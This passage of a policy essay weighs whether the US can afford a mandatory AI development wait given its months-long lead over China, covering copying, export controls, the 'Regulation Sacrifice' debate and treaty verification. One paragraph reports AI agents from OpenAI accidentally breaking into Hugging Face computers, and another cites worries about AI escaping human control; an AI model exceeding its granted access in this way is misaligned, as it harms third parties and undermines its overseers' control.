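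The US could probably adopt the proposed wait without losing its lead, but the wait would add only about four months. Gould and Bostock point out that this is far short of the extra year or two Amodei hopes for. According to Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, Amodei also argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead Chinese projects. Under that limit, a six-month lead is too short for a delay of one or two years, unless the lead grows or China slows down too.

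### What if China depends on copying?

An American delay would also slow Chinese developers if they rely on American models for some of their progress. If a third of their progress comes from copying, a 126-day American delay eventually slows them by 42 days, so the US lead shrinks by only 84 days. If half of their progress comes from copying, the lead shrinks by 63 days.

The proposed wait could at first give Chinese developers an advantage. It restricts research with a new model, but American companies could still sell the model. A Chinese developer with access through false accounts could then train on the model's answers, or use it for research, while American companies were still waiting. To prevent this, lawmakers would have to delay the model's release as well, which would cost companies much more money.

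### Can export controls make room?

The United States tries to widen its lead mainly by limiting what China can buy. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor in whether China could catch up. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that Anthropic asked for tighter controls again in July 2026 and blamed unauthorised distillation for helping Chinese rivals close the gap. Amodei now supports three export control bills, which Mowshowitz lists as Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

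In an essay on how the rivalry might look in 2028, Anthropic suggests that action against both smuggling and distillation might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. A lead that long would change the answer, because with 18 months the US could slow down for a year and still be six months ahead.

This forecast is probably too optimistic. Anthropic competes with Chinese companies and would profit from rules that hold them back. The US already has about seven times China's computing capacity, by Wang's estimate, and spends far more. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* compares Alibaba's plan to invest over $53 billion in three years with plans by four American companies to spend $650 billion in one. Even so, China is only months behind, because following takes less computing power than leading. New controls would also take time to work, because Chinese companies would keep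 the chips they already own.

A much larger lead might also be dangerous. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning from the research group FP Analytics that China might act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work if it thought the US was about to gain a lasting advantage. Tighter controls could therefore make China less willing to agree to a slowdown, though Amodei wants the US to pursue both.

### If the lead is only a few months

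The size of the lead is uncertain. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 162 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and was six months behind when it launched on 23 October, according to a comment by StanislavKrym on *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (2026). On Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, it was only about three months behind in early December, by Raschka's count. If the lead is three months, a 126-day delay would put China about five weeks ahead.

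The true lead is probably longer than three months, because American companies have much stronger unreleased models. But lawmakers can't be sure of that, so they would do better to start with a short wait and lengthen it if the lead holds. Abu Baker argues that the US could slow down for about a month without an agreement with China, as long as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did so together. A slowdown of that length would be safe on any of these estimates.

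### Is a short lead a reason to drop safety rules?

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that leads in AI are too short to justify giving up safety rules. Abiri criticises the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country should give up these rules to win the AI race. This belief assumes that extra speed can produce a durable lead. Abiri replies that the gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. If an advantage disappears that quickly, a country that drops its safety rules gives up lasting protection for a temporary gain.

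The percentages are a poor measure of the gap. They come from Stanford University's AI Index, which compared ratings on Chatbot Arena, and a percentage of an Arena rating depends on where the scale starts. At the time, 9% was a little over 100 points and 2% was under 30, so the best American model's expected share of votes against the best Chinese one fell from about 65% to 54%. The comparison also ended in early 2025, soon after DeepSeek-R1 had closed much of the gap. China has since been about six months behind on broad measures.

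Abiri is right that each American advantage is short-lived, since China usually matches a given American model within months. But by then American companies have released better ones, and no Chinese company has ever led the Epoch index. The overall US lead has therefore lasted much longer than any single advantage, and people who fear losing the race care mostly about that overall lead.

Abiri also argues that good regulation need not slow companies down and can even help them. He acknowledges that much of the research on this question concerns environmental rules. The argument may well hold for audits and incident reports, but it can't apply to a mandatory wait, which exists to slow companies down.

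Defenders of racing can reply that a short lead makes each month more valuable. A two-month delay uses up a twelfth of a two-year lead but a third of a six-month one. Each month also matters more if AI speeds up its own development, because the same lag then means a wider gap in ability. The last few months before superintelligence might therefore determine which country gets an overwhelming advantage.

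Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, thinks the median date for superintelligence could be early 2028 if nobody slows down. Unlike defenders of racing, Jurkovic concludes that avoiding catastrophe may require drastic slowing or a pause within 6 to 12 months. Rapid progress makes both delay and haste more dangerous, so it can't by itself settle whether to slow down.

The disagreement depends on whether a country can turn a lead of a few months into lasting power before the lead fades. Abiri is right that sacrificing safety for speed gains little if it can't, but if it can, even a small chance of losing the lead is a serious drawback of slowing down.

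Bauschard doubts that winning the AI race can give a country lasting power, at least by the route Amodei describes, in which China uses AI-driven drones to dominate democracies. Drones also require minerals, factories, engineers and trained soldiers, and a better model doesn't supply these quickly. Bauschard adds that Amodei warns of AI escaping human control but assumes, when discussing China, that it will keep obeying governments. A country that won the race with an AI it couldn't control would not have gained lasting power.

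No lead has yet given any country lasting power, but today's models are too weak for that to prove much about superintelligence. The reply to Abiri is therefore a good reason to be careful with long delays, but it gives little reason to oppose evaluators or audits, which use up very little of the lead.

### What could an agreement with China replace?

The US could slow down without losing any of its lead if China slowed by the same amount. If the US led by six months, it could slow by that much alone without falling behind. China would have to match a growing share of any longer slowdown: at least six months if the US slowed by a year, and at least 18 months if the US slowed by two years.

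This is one of the main disagreements between Amodei and the AI Futures Project. The project thinks it would take many years to make the risk very small, so an international deal is probably necessary. It wants the US to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China it is serious, and then negotiate. If China refused, the US would resume as slowly as it could without losing. Hal Brands, in the American Enterprise Institute's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026), is more confident that there is room to slow down, but also wants the US to secure matching restraint from China.

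The two governments have agreed on much less than this. In September they set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Amodei welcomed the channel in the second essay. The channel doesn't slow development in either country, but if American AI agents accidentally broke into Chinese computers, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, the US government could use the channel to explain quickly that it had not ordered an attack.

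Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control" (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). The public accounts contain no mention of a limit on training, a shared waiting period or a right to inspect data centres. American lawmakers therefore can't yet count on any delay in China.

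A waiting period would be especially hard to check, because inspectors would need to know which model a company's researchers were using. Satellite images helped Cottier and Bye estimate how many chips a Chinese data centre held, but they can't show what the chips are doing. A limit on the total number of chips would be easier to verify from outside. So even if Amodei is right to prefer ability thresholds for American law, a cap on computing power may suit a treaty better.

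The Institute for Progress's *Preparing for Automated AI R&D* recommends building a data centre whose work outsiders could fully verify, funding research on verification, and having intelligence agencies develop ways of monitoring another country's computing power without its cooperation. These tools would take time to develop, and a treaty would take time to negotiate. The first nuclear arms talks between the US and the Soviet Union lasted two and a half years. If the US had a six-month lead over China and paused completely during talks of that length while China did not, it would lose the lead about two years before the talks ended.
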